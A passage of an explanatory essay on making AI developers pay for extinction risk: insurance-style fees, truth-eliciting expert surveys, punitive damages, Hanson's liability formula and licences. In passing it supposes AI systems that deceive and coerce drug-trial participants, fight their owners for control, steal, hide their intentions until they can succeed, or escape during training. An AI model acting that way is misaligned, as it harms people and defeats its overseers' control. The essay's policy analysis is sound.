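| Everyone alive | $80 quadrillion | $80 million | $800 million | $80 billion |
| A trillion future people | $10 quintillion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $10 trillion |

The largest fee in the table is about four million times the smallest. Experts could narrow the range of probabilities, but a survey of AI specialists can't settle which row to use, because that is a moral question. *V* also depends on how much weight the future gets. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who decides how much consumption to give up to avoid extinction. The planner gives up a substantial share even when the long-run risk is almost negligible, especially if AI brings fast growth and the planner cares almost as much about later years as about the present.

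Experts' probabilities vary widely too. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5 percent, but a tenth of them put it at 25 percent or more. If 1,000 training runs shared the 5 percent equally, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 20,000, and its developer would owe a fee of $4 trillion for the risk to people now alive. No developer could pay that, so the fee would amount to a ban.

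### Paying experts for honest answers

An agency could normally pay forecasters according to how accurate their forecasts are. Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this fails for catastrophes because experts have little interest in a payment that would arrive after one. Their best strategy is to report a risk of zero, which pays the most if no disaster happens. Prediction markets have the same defect. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Trout wants to use, avoids it because those who run it never need to learn the truth. The economist Robin Hanson points out this advantage in *Surprising Popularity*.

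The method comes from Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Respondents choose an answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it proves more common than the respondents predicted. For answer *k*, the score is

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

where *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose the answer and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. Respondents earn further points for predicting accurately.

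The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the agency asks whether a certain kind of training run has an extinction risk above or below 1 in 100 million. Experts who have noticed a dangerous flaw think "above" and expect 40 percent of respondents to agree. Experts who have not noticed it think "below" and expect only 10 percent to say "above". If each side knows how the other reasons, they expect these scores:

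| Expert's real opinion | Expected score for saying "above" | Expected score for saying "below" |
|---|---|---|
| Above | +0.83 | −0.24 |
| Below | −0.14 | +0.04 |

Both kinds of expert expect to do best by being honest, even the first kind, who believe they are in the minority. But this is true only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest too.

Developers have a much stronger reason to lie about the risk than other experts, since a low estimate could save them hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. Trout suggests paying far more for good answers, or ignoring a developer's estimate when setting its fee. Ignoring the estimate would remove the reason to understate the risk but create a reason to exaggerate it, because a high estimate would still raise competitors' fees. Trout would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

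According to Lehmann's review, the method needs many respondents and works only for questions with a fixed set of answers. The survey would therefore have to offer bands of probability. A band from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million would cover fees from $800 million to $8 billion for the same valuation of everyone alive.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind, found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak, and concluded that nobody can yet recommend them for policy. Most are too complicated to explain to the people answering. One of the simpler ones, *reciprocal scoring*, rewards people for matching the forecasts of another group. In a trial with 1,284 people, it produced more accurate forecasts than simply asking, and almost as accurate as rewarding people for matching the actual outcome. But an expert who alone knows about a flaw, and whom a regulator would most want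 to hear from, has little reason to mention it, because the other group's forecasts won't reflect it.

Even if a survey made every expert answer honestly, their answers could still be wrong. If they had all overlooked the same danger, they would report a low risk, and the developer would pay a low fee.

### No claims to correct the price

A car insurer that charges too little soon finds out, because its claims exceed its premiums. In his later paper on regulation by insurance, Trout argues that insurers work hard to understand catastrophic risks when their own money is at stake. He expects no such effort from national compensation funds financed by a flat tax, such as the US oil spill fund, which give companies no reason to be careful.

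A government selling cover against extinction would have even less at stake than such a fund, because it would keep every fee and never pay a claim. Even if it charged a tenth of the right price, its accounts would show a profit every year until the disaster, so no one could tell from them that the fee was too low. Politicians who wanted AI companies to stay in the country would have good reason to keep it low.

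Experience would not help much in estimating the risk either. If each run had a 1 in 100 million chance of causing extinction, the chance that 10,000 runs would all pass safely would be 99.99 percent. If the risk were a hundred times higher, the chance would still be 99 percent. Anyone alive to check the record will also find that extinction hasn't happened, however large the risk was.

Claims from smaller disasters could be used to partly check the experts' estimates. If experts had predicted one $20 billion accident in a decade and there were three, the agency could raise all its estimates, including the one for extinction. That would make sense only if the things that cause ordinary accidents could also cause extinction. A faulty agent that corrupts company records may reveal little about whether a more capable system would deliberately deceive its developer.

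### Is it still insurance?

Insurance cannot transfer the loss from extinction to another party, because everyone would bear it regardless of the contract's terms. Trout's programme would act as insurance for disasters that left a government able to pay, but for disasters that didn't, its premiums would act as a tax on the risk.

Calling the whole programme insurance might lead people to believe the state had prepared for a disaster when it had only charged developers for the risk. After twenty years of fees and no claims, developers could also argue that the government had been overcharging them. That would be a reasonable complaint about most kinds of insurance, but for extinction risk a lack of claims is almost no evidence that the fees were too high.

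The insurance part could also weaken the tax part. Because the government would pay a developer's damages after a smaller disaster, a fee set too low could leave the developer less careful than it would be with no programme. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a California policy paper, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance without liability won't make companies pay for the harm they cause. No court could impose liability after extinction, so the fee alone would have to make developers pay for that risk. If the fee were too low, part of the harm would go unpriced, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes of corrective taxes in general. By 2025 Trout was more cautious. He still thought a well-designed backstop could act like a Pigouvian tax, but warned that a badly designed one would create severe moral hazard and that ways of pricing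 the risk needed considerable work.

### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would charge developers after something has gone wrong but before the worst has happened. He used to campaign for a carbon tax, but he told Filan that he doesn't want a similar tax on AI because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He said nobody can measure that difference accurately beforehand.

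Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They sue. The court makes the developer pay for their injuries and adds *punitive damages* because a system willing to behave like this might have done something far worse. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's share:

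$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for any court to compensate. *C*_P is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C*_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system. *E*_P measures how far precautions against this victim's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of a huge disaster, and *E*_A is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

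Suppose the earlier training run, with *N* at $800 million, is likely to cause $40 million of ordinary harm. A victim with a $1 million injury would get $20 million in punitive damages if the last ratio were 1, and $4 million if it were 0.2. With a ratio of 1, if lawsuits covered all the expected harm, the developer would pay $800 million in punitive damages, the same as Trout's fee. But a jury would know how the system had failed, which people surveyed before the run could only guess.

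Trout has four objections to this plan, and Weil had already answered parts of them in his interview with Filan. One is Trout's legal objection that the plan is an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil agrees that courts probably won't adopt the plan on their own, since they now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. State legislatures could change that rule, and a statute would also give developers fair warning, which might satisfy the Supreme Court.

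Trout also doubts that courts will find many harms that signal an extinction risk. Weil replies that it is enough for developers to expect such cases. But in *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) he concedes that the plan fails for dangers that give no warning, and those may include the worst ones. A system capable of killing everyone might also be able to hide its intentions until it could succeed.

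Trout expects courts to improvise estimates that vary wildly and ignore much of the available information. Weil thinks very inaccurate jury estimates are acceptable as long as they are not biased, because developers will respond to what they expect to pay on average. That is convincing for a company that faces dozens of cases, but with only one or two, an unlucky company could go bankrupt while a more dangerous one paid little.

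Trout's remaining worry is that developers would gain more by spending money on lawyers than on safety work. Weil's closest answer is to make them buy liability insurance, which would give a cautious insurer a say in what they release. However, he estimates that current policies cover at most about $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. He also admits, in an online reply, that developers might prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk, so he wants the last ratio in the formula to count heavily.

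Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February in which Weil would again propose punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

Hanson made an earlier proposal along these lines in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, so he would make developers liable regardless of fault, require them to carry insurance, and set damages by the formula

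$$D=(M+H)\times F^{N}$$

*H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose *M* and *F*. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the owners monitored the system negligently, and that the system improved itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property.

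With *M* at $1 million, *H* at $10 million and *F* at 3, a case with three signs would cost $297 million and one with all eight would cost about $72 billion. With *F* at 2, they would cost $88 million and $2.8 billion. Hanson wanted a rule that didn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. A jury could apply his formula without one, but lawmakers would need some idea of the risk to choose *F*. Weil objects that several signs are matters of degree and that there is no good reason to weight them equally. With *F* at 3, a jury that counted a fourth sign would triple the bill.

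One reader, in a response also called *Foom Liability*, at first saw the plan as a near-total ban on advanced AI. On reflection, the reader preferred the plan to a pause and suggested requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Weil thinks an insurer would currently sell at most about $10 billion of coverage.

### Paying people before they are put at risk

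Neither Trout's fee nor these lawsuits would pay most of the people whose lives a developer had put at risk. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that the developer should pay them in advance, while they can still spend the money. He compares the risk to that of aircraft crashing into the houses below. If the risk is small enough and the profit large enough, a developer could pay everyone for accepting the danger and still have money left.

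If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 100 million risk of death is worth 10 cents a person. Sending 10 cents to each of 8 billion people would probably cost more than the payments themselves. At a risk of 1 in a million, each person would get $10 and the developer would owe $80 billion.

Critics object to almost every part of the idea. Some people would refuse any sum, so a rule requiring everyone's consent would let one person stop the project. Others would ask for more as they grew richer, or as the danger came closer and left them less time to enjoy the money. A developer might offer humanity a slightly larger share of the wealth from a future superintelligence, which would cost the developer nothing today and make nobody safer. Whoever set the probability of extinction would have no past cases to base it on, and could use that power against any activity they disliked. Several critics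 add that a payment made before the loss isn't insurance.

The last point is correct but doesn't count against the proposal, which is closer to buying permission. Refusal is a harder problem. If people must accept the payment, the developer is no longer buying their permission, and Soares's plan becomes a tax whose revenue goes to the public. Soares doesn't expect any government to adopt the plan. He presents it as a matter of principle, and in practice supports a worldwide, state-enforced halt to advanced AI development.

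### Licences and bans

Putting a price on a risk lets anyone who pays take it. That is sensible for pollution, since a factory that emits a little too much this year can emit less next year. Extinction cannot be corrected afterward, so perhaps a developer should have to show that a system is safe enough before training or releasing it, however much the developer can pay.

A licence also requires less arithmetic. A regulator that refused any training run with a risk above 1 in 100 million would need to estimate *p*, but not the dollar value of humanity. It could instead require particular tests without stating a probability. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on an activity can lead to smaller mistakes than a price when harm rises steeply and the cost of preventing it is uncertain, as seems to be the case with extinction risk.

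*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) discusses both approaches. Its sample tax is *T* = *RM*, where *R* is an AI system's revenue and *M* is its degree of misalignment, from 0 to 1. The tax on a system with $10 billion of revenue and an *M* of 0.1 would be $1 billion. The tax could never exceed the revenue, however many people the system might kill, and it would be zero for a model that escaped during training, before earning any revenue. A licence to release the most capable systems would apply earlier, but large companies might capture the regulator and use the rules against startups.

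Weil doesn't trust officials to simply approve or reject a system, because they know less than its developers. He would have the regulator decide how much insurance the system needs, and allow it if an insurer would sell that much at a price the developer could afford. This could work for a $5 billion accident. But insurers have no money at stake in an extinction, for the same reason that the government doesn't, so officials would have to make the decision themselves.

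Weil also thinks a ban would be extraordinarily hard to enforce worldwide. A fee has a similar weakness, because a developer that refused to pay it in the United States could train the same model in another country. Americans would then face the same risk, and their government would not have collected the fee.
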